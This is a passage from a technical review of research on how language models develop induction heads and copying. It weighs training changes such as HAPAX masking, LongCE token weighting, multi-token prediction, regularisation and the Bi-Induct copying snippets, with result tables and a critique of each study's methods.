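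Similar tokens are another possible source. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, so HAPAX doesn't treat them as a repeat, but the model represents them similarly. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also masked pairs of similar tokens. This version masked 52.5% of the text, and its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% lower than the ordinary model's.

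#### Effects on abstractive tasks

The researchers tested few-shot learning on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%, so a large drop in copying had little effect on the average.

However, a model can sometimes succeed on these tasks by copying. The task of naming a musician's instrument, for example, has only four possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. HAPAX then averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On the instrument task, the ordinary model's score fell from 23.9% to zero.

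The second test is also biased, because it favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition. When a task has only two labels, every example in the prompt carries the wrong one, so avoiding that label helps. On sentiment classification, HAPAX improved from 17.4% to 36.8% when the examples no longer included the right answer, while the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Neither result is a good measure of how well the model understood the task.

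The fairest comparison is on tasks such as translation or forming plurals, where the answer rarely appears in the examples anyway. Excluding the target answer barely changes accuracy on these tasks, as the table of average accuracies shows.

| Abstractive tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| All 34, target excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
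| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 18.3% |
| Word forms and meanings, target excluded | 30.3% | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Translation into English, target excluded | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |

HAPAX did better on both groups. It put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. Translation accuracy was low in all three models, so the differences there are weaker evidence.

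The stricter version did much worse on average, though it still beat the ordinary model on translation. Masking half the text probably removed much that was useful for things other than copying. Similar words often have related meanings, and predicting one after seeing another may give the model practice it needs for some abstractive tasks.

These results suggest that models don't have to form induction heads suddenly before they can learn abstractive tasks. With the target answer excluded, the two models began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and remained important. The HAPAX model also seems to have spread its use of context over more heads. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads cut the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero but reduced the HAPAX model's accuracy much less.

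The results are still consistent with the weaker idea that a few induction heads serve as a stepping stone, since one head still reached a high prefix-matching score and the model could still copy to some extent. But if one gradually formed head is enough, there is little reason to expect more to help with abstractive tasks.

HAPAX isn't a better way to train a general model. At step 5,000 its validation loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the randomly masked one, because it was so bad at predicting repeats. Its text was less repetitive, though. GPT-4o-mini rated 100 continuations from each model and judged 84% of the ordinary model's not fluent, and the examples shown fall into loops. It rated the HAPAX model's text somewhat fluent more often.

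#### Larger models and other seeds

The pattern held in models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens. HAPAX averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. With the target answer excluded, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%, and HAPAX scored higher on all 29 tasks that showed a significant difference. HAPAX was again much weaker at copying.

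The main one-billion-parameter results come from a single random seed. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models from other seeds, using different hardware and a different number format. The two ordinary models had 8 and 9 heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8, while the two HAPAX models had 1 and 2. The timing of abstractive learning was also similar. The effect on induction heads therefore looks robust, but small differences on individual tasks may not be. The random-masking control has only one run, which stopped at 5,000 steps, so it can't show how random masking would affect abstractive tasks by the end of training.

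### What the loss-difference measure tracks

HAPAX also casts doubt on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used to link induction heads to in-context learning, which is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. This difference jumped early in training in the ordinary model, as usual, but fell over time in the HAPAX model, even though the HAPAX model learned abstractive tasks about as well. In the runs with extra seeds, the difference levelled off at about 0.42 nats in the ordinary models, while in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then went negative.

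An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 15% of tokens at position 50 complete a repeated pair, rising to 35% at position 500 because there is more earlier text to repeat. An ordinary model has a loss of 3 on new material and 1 on repeats at both positions. Its average loss is 2.7 at position 50 and 2.3 at position 500. The difference is 0.4 nats, even though the model is no better at predicting new material at position 500 than at position 50. A model with a loss of 3 on new material and 5 on repeats would average 3.3 and 3.7, a difference of −0.4.

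To remove this effect, Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure using only texts where induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Both models now improved gradually, with no significant difference between them, and the HAPAX model had the lower loss at both positions.

So the sudden jump comes mostly from better copying. The original measure still shows how much a model gains from context overall, including from copying. But it is a poor guide to few-shot learning on abstractive tasks, as the ablations by Yin and Steinhardt also suggested. It is especially poor for judging an objective that gives extra weight to repeated tokens, because such an objective could raise the measure just by strengthening copying. Reporting the restricted version as well would show whether anything else had improved.

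### Giving more weight to tokens that need context

Together, *Patterning* and HAPAX show that token weights can change the number and strength of induction heads. The evidence for reducing them is much better, since it comes from models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and includes tests of copying and few-shot learning. The evidence for increasing them comes from two-layer models about a thousand times smaller, which Wang and Murfet judged by head scores and loss.

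Lindqvist and Orvieto come closest to testing higher weights in a larger model. They worked mainly with linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of comparing the current token with each earlier position. Linear-attention models tend to be worse than ordinary transformers at recalling details from far back, so they have more room to improve. In most runs of their main models, with about 340 million parameters, Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the loss weights only for the last 20% of training.

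Their simplest scheme gave a weight of 5 to tokens that completed a rare repeated pair. The others were based on LongCE, a method by Lizhe Fang and colleagues that gives more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context than with a short one:

w = min(p_long / p_short, 5)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 with the full context and 0.2 with only recent text, LongCE weights the token by the ratio of the two, which is 3. A thresholded version leaves the weight at 1 unless the ratio exceeds about 2.7, so a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would have a weight of 1 instead of 2. The threshold excludes tokens that a longer context makes only slightly easier to predict, which are unlikely to depend on recalling a specific detail.

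The table shows results for one linear-attention model. Recall is the average accuracy on six tests that require finding an answer in a document. In the "exact cue" version, the prompt ends with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, so literal matching is enough to find it.

| Extra weight on | Recall | Recall with exact cue | Rise in general loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
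| No tokens | 27.1% | 43.6% | – |
| Rare repeated pairs | 29.0% | 49.5% | 0.016 |
| Tokens chosen by LongCE | 32.9% | 52.3% | 0.087 |
| Tokens chosen by thresholded LongCE | 33.3% | 51.7% | 0.033 |

All three schemes improved recall and raised the general loss. Extra weight on repeated pairs helped least, particularly with the original prompts, which usually don't repeat the words before the answer. Its lower total weight doesn't fully explain the gap. In a smaller model, Lindqvist and Orvieto raised the weight on repeated pairs to 6.5, which added about as much total weight as thresholded LongCE and raised the general loss by the same amount, but the gains were still smaller. An objective that targets only exact repeats may therefore be too narrow even for extractive tasks.

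Thresholded LongCE also raised an ordinary transformer's average recall from 36.9% to 42.5%, and its recall with the exact cue from 68.3% to 73.1%. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 26.2 to 27.7. Even a model that can already copy well may therefore benefit from weighting. However, each setting had only one training run, and better recall doesn't necessarily mean more induction heads. The model might have learned to make better use of the ones it had.

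LongCE by itself would do little to make the circuit form earlier. At the start of training, a model can't use distant context, so p_long and p_short are about equal and nearly every token gets a weight of 1. LongCE adds extra weight only once the model has begun to learn to use that context. Lindqvist and Orvieto used thresholded LongCE throughout training in one model, which extracted facts from documents more accurately (48.9%) than a model trained with it only at the end (39.1%). But they had also added repeated sentences to the text for both models, and these may have helped the circuit start to form. *RWKV-X* (2025) describes a language model trained with LongCE only in a final long-context stage of one billion tokens. A rule based on repeated pairs depends only on the text, so it works from the first training step.

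A separate model could also choose which tokens to weight more heavily. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) tested several schemes that weight tokens by comparing predictions from long and short contexts, and found that unequal weights improved long-context abilities. The model that supplied the short-context predictions could be much smaller than the one being trained. A small, fully trained model that supplied both sets of predictions could identify the tokens that need context before the larger model has learned to use it.

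*Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes several other weighting schemes that would do little for induction or even work against it. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well, so it would reduce the weight of repeated tokens once the circuit began to work. The paper's own scheme uses TF-IDF, a statistic that is high for words frequent in one document but rare elsewhere. A repeated name would get a high weight, but its first appearance, which induction can't predict, would probably count as much as its second.

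The most promising design for a larger test of whether weighting can strengthen the circuit would give extra weight to rare repeated pairs from the first step, then return to equal weights once the heads have formed. Wang and Murfet similarly suggest that it may be enough to intervene during short critical periods, after which ordinary training could finish developing the structure. Returning to equal weights would also give the model time to unlearn its exaggerated expectation of repetition. The ordinary next-token loss would then determine how many of the extra heads remain.

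## Multi-token prediction and regularisation

Developers must define a repeat before they can weight repeated tokens, and an induction head before they can reward its attention pattern. Multi-token prediction and regularisation are broader changes to training that need neither definition but can still affect copying. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. Regularisation limits how a model fits its training data, for example by keeping its weights small.

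### Predicting several tokens ahead

Under multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next n tokens at every position:

L_multi = −(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_i log p_i(x_(t+i) | all tokens up to t), for i = 1 to n

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, built models with a shared trunk, which contains most of the layers, and n output heads on top. Each output head is a whole transformer layer, not an attention head. The i-th output head reads the trunk's output and predicts the token i steps ahead, without access to the other output heads' predictions. With n = 1, the training loss is the usual next-token loss. For each extra output head, they removed a layer from the trunk so that the models they compared had equal numbers of parameters. A trained model can discard the extra output heads and generate one token at a time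 as usual, in which case any benefit comes from the effect of the extra predictions on the trunk during training.

Suppose a story contains the invented name Zorbix, which splits into "Zor" and "bix", and reads "Zorbix found a shell. Then Zorbix". At the second "Zor", the induction circuit can predict the next token, "bix". If the name were common in the training data, a stored association would work just as well. With n = 2, the model also has to predict "bix" one position earlier, at "Then". No stored association links "Then" to "bix", so the model has to predict that the name will recur and copy its second token from the first mention.

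Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that learning to move information between positions in this way helps induction heads form. The help is indirect, because the lookup at "Then" isn't induction, as "Then" has no earlier occurrence to match. Even in an exact repeat, such as a b c a b c, the ordinary induction circuit doesn't predict the token two steps ahead. To predict the second c from the second a, a head would have to attend to the first c, and that position would have to store the token two places back. A previous-token head stores only the b there.

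### The experiment with two-token names

Gloeckle and colleagues tested induction in models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained the models on children's stories with either the next-token loss or the two-token loss, with two runs for each. They then took 100 unseen stories and replaced the characters' names with random two-token names. The first token of a name depends on the story's meaning, but once the name has appeared, predicting its second token relies almost purely on induction. They measured accuracy on those second tokens. Perfect accuracy was impossible because some tokens in the new names never occurred in the training stories.

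At 30 million parameters and below, the two-token models did far better than the next-token models, some of which learned almost no induction. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters and above. Gloeckle and colleagues report that two-token prediction hurts performance on this test once a model has learned induction, since the task then needs only next-token prediction.

Small size alone can't explain why the next-token models failed, since the even smaller models that Wang and Murfet trained on more varied text formed induction heads. The children's stories may have been the problem. If they use a small set of familiar names, a model can memorise most second tokens.

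Results with different training data support this explanation. Gloeckle and colleagues trained new models on a mixture of nine parts books to one part children's stories. Induction formed much earlier and reached a higher level, and the advantage of two-token prediction disappeared except in the two smallest models. Scores rose partly because the mixture contained the name tokens that the stories lacked, but that doesn't explain why the gap between the two losses closed. Training on better text seems to have provided most of the benefit of two-token prediction.

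The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the two-token models had more induction heads, stronger ones or some other way of copying. It also provides little evidence about timing, because training ran for up to 90 passes through the data and the researchers scored each model at whichever pass gave its best test result.

### Larger models

By contrast, the benefit to programming grows with model size. In Gloeckle and colleagues' models trained on code, four-token prediction lowered the share of basic Python problems solved at the first attempt from 1.8% to 1.0% at 300 million parameters, but raised it from 26.0% to 30.5% at 13 billion. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) also describes the benefit of multi-token prediction as limited for smaller models. Since the gain in induction had disappeared by 100 million parameters, simple induction is unlikely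 to explain the gain in programming. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that more advanced forms of in-context reasoning are involved.

Their results on natural language were mixed. With 7 billion parameters, two-token prediction made no difference on multiple-choice tests and four-token prediction did slightly worse, though both improved summaries after fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model scored higher than the baseline after 200 billion training tokens but lower after 500 billion. The researchers interpreted this as the same pattern they saw with induction, where the extra prediction helps a model find a useful circuit when data is limited but hurts performance once the circuit exists. If so, it would make sense to drop the extra prediction partway through training. Adding it late seems to do little, since fine-tuning the already trained Llama 2 with four-token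 prediction brought no significant improvement.

Multi-token prediction has since become common. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Its popularity is weak evidence that it improves learning, because the extra output heads also speed up generation by drafting tokens for the model to check.

Teoh trained models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Predicting three extra tokens made perplexity worse at every size. In the largest model, it rose from 10.57 to 10.89, even though the extra modules added 26% to the computation per token. None of the tests isolates copying. The closest is probably LAMBADA, which requires a model to use a whole passage to predict its last word. The multi-token models were less accurate at three of the four sizes, by less than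 one percentage point each time. That fits the earlier finding that the benefit to induction is gone by 100 million parameters.

Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, trains the trunk and the extra modules to match the model's own next-token predictions instead of the actual tokens. In the Zorbix example, the extra prediction at "Then" would imitate whatever the model predicts at "Zor". This lowered the perplexity of the largest model to 10.74. Nobody has tested whether it also removes the early help with induction, but it probably would, because until the model can copy at "Zor", its prediction there is not a useful target for the extra prediction at "Then".

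### Circuits for finding a path

No one appears to have repeated the test with two-token names, or to have measured induction heads in a model trained on text with multi-token prediction. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence about circuits, using a path-finding puzzle called a star graph. Several paths lead out from a start node. The model receives a list of links, the end node and the start node, and has to write out the path that reaches the end. Only the first step is hard, since each later step follows from the node before it. With two paths of five nodes, next-token training never exceeded 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while two-token training reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

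To find out why, Huang and colleagues studied a simplified transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. One of its inputs was:

3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, then 0 (the end) and 3 (the start)

The path is 3, 6, 0, so the model has to answer 6. The two-token model did this in two steps.

1. The first layer attends to the previous position. The final position thereby picks up 0, the end node, and the 0 in the link "6 0" picks up 6.
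2. The second layer matches the 0 at the final position with the 0 in the link, and retrieves the 6 stored there.

These are the previous-token attention and matching of the induction circuit, rearranged to find what came *before* an earlier occurrence.

Huang and colleagues proved that, in this model, next-token training initially pushes the first layer away from the previous position. An untrained second layer averages over the whole input. The answer, 6, is somewhere in that input but never just before the final position, so attending to the previous position doesn't help. The two-token loss adds a second target, 0, which is always just before the final position. The output that predicts it reads directly from the first layer, so the first layer can learn before the second does. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, previous-token attention emerges last because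 the first layer can learn it only after the second layer has learned.

This shows how an extra prediction could shorten the delay, but the result depends largely on the layout of the puzzle. In ordinary text, the token two steps ahead is rarely the one just behind. Most multi-token models also place their extra output heads after the whole trunk, so the signal still has to pass through every layer. Huang and colleagues still found the same attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths of five nodes. However, *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) reports that the design from Gloeckle and colleagues solved graphs with two paths of five nodes but failed on larger ones, so success may depend on the training set-up.

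*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) also analyses how errors in predicting the second token train the shared part of a model. Its theory covers a single-layer transformer, which can't contain the ordinary induction circuit.

### Copying that arrives late

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) compare the development of copying to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. They trained Llama-style models with 162 million parameters and 12 layers on 40 billion tokens of general text. To test copying, they used prompts that each contained 50 random sequences, averaging 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to supply the six tokens that completed that sequence.

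The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. This is much later than the usual phase change. With batches of this size, the formula for natural text predicts that prefix matching will start to climb after about 0.4 billion tokens. In the same models, the fall in loss between early and late tokens in the context had stopped growing by about 1.85 billion training tokens. So the surge probably came from copying becoming reliable over long, crowded contexts, well after the circuit first formed.

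The scoring may also exaggerate how sudden the surge was. If a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each token right, it gets all six right only 12% of the time. At 90% per token the figure is 53%, and at 97% it is 83%.

Accuracy depended more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of text. Doubling the batch size roughly doubled the text needed to reach the same accuracy, whereas the formula for prefix matching implies an increase of about 55%. A higher learning rate made the surge earlier and stronger. The paper gives the standard learning rate as 0.1, which is extremely high for this type of optimiser and could be a misprint. This makes the paper's timings hard to compare with those of other studies.

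Lv and colleagues also scored every attention head by multiplying its prefix-matching attention by a measure of copying, which is computed from the head's weights and ranges from −1 to 1. In the one model they show, strong induction heads appeared in shallower layers before deeper ones.

Regularisation is known to speed up grokking, so the paper tested two kinds. Attention dropout randomly disables attention weights during training. At a rate of 10%, it moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion, though accuracy then fluctuated more. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights towards zero, did not bring the surge forward. Both raised the final accuracy, but the paper shows the gains only in a graph.

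Lv and colleagues present this as a way to improve in-context performance, but they tested only copying. They lacked the computing power to train models that could do few-shot tasks well. They also reported no head scores for the regularised models.

Dropout may also do more harm than good. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, with one pass over the training data, models trained without dropout had lower language-modelling loss and better grammar. After fine-tuning, they also did better on SQuAD, an extractive test where any improvement in copying from dropout should have helped. Lv and colleagues applied dropout only to attention and did not report its effect on the loss, so this milder form might still be worthwhile. Weight decay of 0.1 is already common in pre-training, so there is little to gain from adding it.

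### Learning all tokens at a similar rate

*Learning Is Not A Race* (Yang, Puli and Ranganath, 2025) addresses a different obstacle to copying. A model may quickly find a shortcut that works for most tokens. Those tokens then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the model can memorise the remaining ones instead of learning a general rule. The single-token statistics that delayed induction in the Markov-chain experiments were a similar shortcut.

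Yang and colleagues slow down the easy tokens by penalising large margins, the gaps between the logit of the correct token, f_k, and the logits of the others, f_c. With V tokens in the vocabulary, their main loss for one prediction is:

L_E1 = −log p(correct token) + λ · log(1 + (1/(V−1)) · Σ (f_k − f_c)²), over all wrong tokens c

Suppose there are three tokens, with a logit of 4 for the correct one and 1 and 0 for the others. The margins are 3 and 4, the ordinary loss is 0.07 and the penalty is 2.60. Doubling all the logits would cut the ordinary loss to 0.003 but raise the penalty to 3.93, so with λ = 1 the total loss would rise and training would not favour the extra confidence. A second version, E2, penalises the variance of the margins. A third, E3, replaces the whole loss with the squared distance from fixed target logits.

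The synthetic task was to copy a short string of letters from the start of a long text to its end. In 80% of the texts, the padding in between repeated the string with every letter shifted one place forward in the alphabet ("gravity" became "hsbwjuz"), so a model could decode the padding instead of copying the original. In the other 20%, the padding was random and only copying worked.

A four-layer transformer trained on 400 texts, each with five letters to copy and 2,000 letters of padding, fitted its training data perfectly under either loss. On new texts, it got only about 30% of letters right with ordinary training, but all of them right with the E2 penalty and a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises.

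The E1 version was sensitive to its settings. The table shows per-letter accuracy on new texts of the easier kind, averaged over ten runs.

| Penalty | Warm-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 24.6% |
| λ = 2 | No | 8.0% |
| λ = 4 | No | 59.3% |
| λ = 4 | Yes | 78.0% |
| λ = 8 | Yes | 69.3% |

E1 with warm-up also raised average accuracy on star graphs, from 28.9% to 65.5% with two paths of three nodes and from 0.1% to 11.7% with five paths. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to repeat a label inserted into sentences, E1 with warm-up raised accuracy from 86.3% to 98.1% on the King James Bible and from 70.3% to 76.6% on Shakespeare.

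The study did not measure induction heads, and its synthetic task does not require them. The letter to copy is always the same distance back, so a head can find it by position alone. The results show that a penalty on confidence can steer a model away from a shortcut, but not that it would help the model learn prefix matching.

In pre-training, the penalty would also distort the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, λ = 1 and equal logits for all the wrong tokens, the loss is lowest when the model gives a completely predictable token a probability of about 0.84. That adds 0.17 nats to the next-token loss on each such token, including those in long repeated passages, where a good induction circuit is most useful.

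## Copying sequences mixed into the training text

Developers can also add a copying objective through the data, without changing the loss formula. They mix in sequences that a model can predict only by copying, and the ordinary next-token loss then rewards copying on those sequences. If a share ρ of the predicted tokens comes from the added sequences, the average loss is:

L = (1 − ρ) · L_text + ρ · L_copy

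Dividing the loss by 1 − ρ gives L_text + λ · L_copy, where λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). This doesn't change which weights minimise the loss, and it has the same form as adding an auxiliary loss with weight λ. When 1% of the tokens come from copying sequences, λ is about 0.01.

Like token weighting, this method doesn't require choosing heads or target positions. Token weighting makes the model overestimate repetition in natural text, but this method can avoid that if the model can tell the copying sequences from natural text. The main drawback is that the added sequences use compute that could have gone to natural text.

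### Bi-Induct

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *What Matters More for In-Context Learning under Matched Compute Budgets*, tested this idea in pre-training with a method they call Bi-Induct. Each added sequence, or snippet, contains 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again in one of two orders. With three tokens instead of 20, the versions are:

- forward copying: r1 r2 r3, space, r1 r2 r3
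- backward copying: r1 r2 r3, space, r3 r2 r1
- balanced: a coin flip chooses the direction of each snippet

The backward version is a control. It adds just as much synthetic text, but the induction circuit would predict the wrong tokens in it.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model's loss on the random first half of a snippet can be no lower than about 10.7 nats per token, while perfect copying would bring the loss on the second half close to zero. Olsson and colleagues describe repeating arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning, and Bi-Induct tests whether training a model to do this helps with other forms of few-shot learning.

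Before each example of natural text, the training program inserts a snippet with probability:

m(t) = 0.5 · (1 − t/T)

Here t is the number of natural tokens so far and T is the planned total for the run. The rate therefore starts at 50% and falls steadily towards zero. Sabry and Belz wanted most of the copying sequences to come early, when the circuit forms, and few to come later, when they could interfere with training.

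They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, using about 20 tokens per parameter. At each size, the ordinary model and the three Bi-Induct models had the same number of updates and sequence length, so they used equal compute. The main results are averages over three random seeds.

### How much text the snippets displaced

A rate that falls linearly from 50% to zero averages 25%, or one snippet for every four natural examples. Each snippet has 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 tokens. How much natural text the snippets displace depends on packing, which means putting several short texts into one training sequence.

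With packing, each natural example of 1,024 tokens would come with about 0.25 × 41 ≈ 10 snippet tokens, so the snippets would displace about 1% of the text. Without packing, each snippet takes up a whole 1,024-token sequence, most of it padding. With 0.25 snippet sequences for every natural one, snippets would make up 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the training sequences.

Sabry and Belz write that they did not use packing in their comparisons, which suggests that the 20% figure is the right one. Their tests of snippet length support this. In the 0.13B model, with an initial rate of 25%, they tried forward copying with spans of 5, 20 and 500 tokens. With packing, the longest snippets would have displaced about 11% of the text and the shortest about 0.1%. Yet perplexity was almost the same for all three (23.8, 23.9 and 24.0), and well above the ordinary model's 21.8. The increase depended on the number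 of snippets and hardly at all on their length, as expected if every snippet took up a whole sequence.

The snippets therefore probably used about a fifth of the compute but supplied only about 1% of the tokens the model had to predict. That is a lot of compute for a weak objective, and packing would avoid most of it.

### What happened to the heads

Sabry and Belz scored the heads at the end of training, on random sequences with a span of 500 tokens. They counted how many of the top 2% of heads in each layer, which is always one head in these models, had a positive score. For each model size, the table compares the ordinary model with the Bi-Induct version they considered best.

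| Model | Layers | Heads counted, ordinary | Heads counted, Bi-Induct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 12 | 3 | 5 (balanced) |
| 0.5B | 30 | 7 | 8 (balanced) |
| 1B | 30 | 12 | 6 (forward) |

They also report that with Bi-Induct, induction heads appeared about three layers closer to the input in the 0.13B model and two layers closer in the 0.5B model. Among the 1B models, however, the ordinary model's induction heads appeared closest to the input, around layers 10 and 11, and scored higher than those in any Bi-Induct model.

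With this batch size, the formula for natural text predicts that prefix matching will start rising after about 1,700 updates, or 110 million tokens. This is about 4% of the way through the smallest run and less than 1% of the way through the largest. Any effect on timing would have ended long before Sabry and Belz measured the heads.

The 1B result also qualifies the paper's main claim about heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, another version of the same study, states in its abstract that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity". By these counts, Bi-Induct added two heads at one of the three sizes and one head at another, but at 1B, the largest size, the ordinary model had twice as many as the Bi-Induct model.

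The counts are rough. A layer with five strong induction heads counts the same as a layer with one weak one. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so the count also depends on a cut-off that the paper doesn't give. In a separate set of 0.13B runs with six seeds, the balanced version had four heads by this measure instead of five.

In those runs, the ordinary model had two induction heads with scores above a stricter threshold of 0.5. With an initial rate of 50%, forward copying gave three, balanced copying four and backward copying one. Raising the initial rate to 100% reduced the numbers for forward and balanced copying to one each.

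The highest scores were close to 1 in the two smaller sizes but well below 0.5 in every 1B model. Sabry and Belz suggest that wider layers may spread copying over more heads. Averaging over seeds could also lower the peak and raise the count. If three runs each had a head scoring 0.9, but in different layers, the average would be about 0.3 in each of those layers. The difference between 12 and 6 might therefore partly reflect how consistently the heads formed in the same layers.

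### Few-shot performance and perplexity

The table gives average accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks, with three examples per prompt, and on 19 function-style tasks, with ten examples per prompt. The function-style tasks include capitalising a word, naming the next item in a series and picking the first word in a list.

| Model | Training | Standard benchmarks | Function-style tasks | Perplexity |
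|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Ordinary | 22.7% | 5.3% | 21.8 |
| | Forward | 21.9% | 4.1% | 25.8 |
| | Backward | 22.5% | 3.8% | 26.2 |
| | Balanced | 22.4% | 5.2% | 26.2 |
| 0.5B | Ordinary | 23.6% | 9.6% | 16.0 |
| | Forward | 23.9% | 7.8% | 17.9 |
| | Backward | 22.8% | 8.4% | 18.2 |
| | Balanced | 23.3% | 10.4% | 18.2 |
| 1B | Ordinary | 24.2% | 20.0% | 14.1 |
| | Forward | 23.9% | 15.2% | 14.9 |
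| | Backward | 23.6% | 14.7% | 14.9 |
| | Balanced | 24.3% | 14.9% | 14.9 |

The near-equal results on standard benchmarks are weak evidence about in-context learning, because the models were close to guessing on several of them. For example, all 12 averages were between 47% and 52% on a test with two options per question. The small lead for forward copying at 0.5B comes from a single yes/no test, BoolQ, where it scored 60.5% and the ordinary model scored 53.4%. Without that test, the ordinary model would have been slightly ahead.

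The function-style tasks are more informative at 1B, where the ordinary model scored about five points higher than all three Bi-Induct models. It did better even at picking the first of three listed words, where copying practice might have been expected to help. It was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained with forward copying.

Ten of the 19 tasks are extractive, meaning the answer is one of the words in the question. The published scores for these ten average 20.3% for the ordinary 1B model, 16.4% for forward copying and 14.2% for backward copying. On the other nine tasks the averages are 19.8%, 13.8% and 15.3%. Forward copying may therefore have helped a little with extractive tasks compared with backward copying, which displaced the same amount of text. But any gain was too small to make up for the harm done by the snippets.

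Sabry and Belz also shuffled the answers among the examples in each prompt. The ordinary 1B model's average fell from 20.0% to 17.4%, and the forward-copying model's from 15.2% to 12.6%. The gap stayed at 4.8 points, so it doesn't seem to come from the ordinary model making better use of how questions and answers were paired. But shuffled answers still show what kind of answer to give, and the ordinary model gained more from extra examples. Its average rose by 10.2 points from one example to ten, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 for the Bi-Induct models.

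All the Bi-Induct models had higher perplexity on natural text. For forward copying, the difference is about 0.17 nats per token at 0.13B, 0.11 at 0.5B and 0.06 at 1B. Sabry and Belz take this to mean that larger models can absorb the synthetic text more easily. But the larger models also trained on more text, and losing a fifth of 20 billion tokens may matter less than losing a fifth of 2.6 billion. The direction of copying made little difference to perplexity, which also suggests that much of the increase comes from displacing natural text.

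A fourth kind of model, trained on the same reduced amount of natural text as the Bi-Induct models but without snippets, would have helped to show whether the snippets did harm. If it did as badly as the Bi-Induct models, the snippets would be harmless. Without this control, the results show that Bi-Induct was a poor use of compute as Sabry and Belz ran it, but not that practice at copying hurts few-shot learning.

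### Do the snippets create redundant heads?

Sabry and Belz then disabled the best induction head in every layer and compared the damage with that from disabling one random head per layer. The table gives the percentage change in the function-style average relative to the intact model. The last column is the change from disabling induction heads minus the change from disabling random heads.

| Model | Training | Induction heads | Random heads | Difference |
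|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Ordinary | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 |
| | Forward | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| | Backward | −5.3 | +5.3 | −10.6 |
| | Balanced | −19.2 | 0.0 | −19.2 |
| 0.5B | Ordinary | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| | Forward | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| | Backward | −8.3 | −1.2 | −7.1 |
| | Balanced | −12.5 | 0.0 | −12.5 |
| 1B | Ordinary | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| | Forward | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |
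| | Backward | −12.9 | +0.7 | −13.6 |
| | Balanced | −8.7 | −4.0 | −4.7 |

Disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling random heads in all 12 cases, and the ordinary model had the largest drop at each size. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training concentrates induction in a few heads that the model depends on, while Bi-Induct spreads it over more heads, which can compensate for each other.

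The evidence for backup heads is weak. After the effect of disabling random heads is subtracted, the 0.5B models with forward and balanced copying depended more on their induction heads than the ordinary model did. The 0.13B figures look large mainly because the scores are so low. A relative fall of 22.6% from an average of 5.3% is only 1.2 percentage points, and disabling random heads appeared to improve the same model by 0.9 points.

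At 1B, redundancy also fits badly with the head counts, since the ordinary model had more induction heads than the Bi-Induct models. Backward copying reduced the drop about as much as forward copying did, although it gave the model no practice at forward induction. A simpler explanation is that the induction heads in the Bi-Induct models contributed less to these tasks.

The ablation was also quite broad. It disabled 12 heads in each 0.13B model and 30 in each of the others, so most of the disabled heads in the ordinary 0.13B model were not induction heads, even by the study's generous count. With its 30 heads disabled, the ordinary 1B model still averaged about 16.1%, more than any intact Bi-Induct model, so some of its lead came from something other than those heads.

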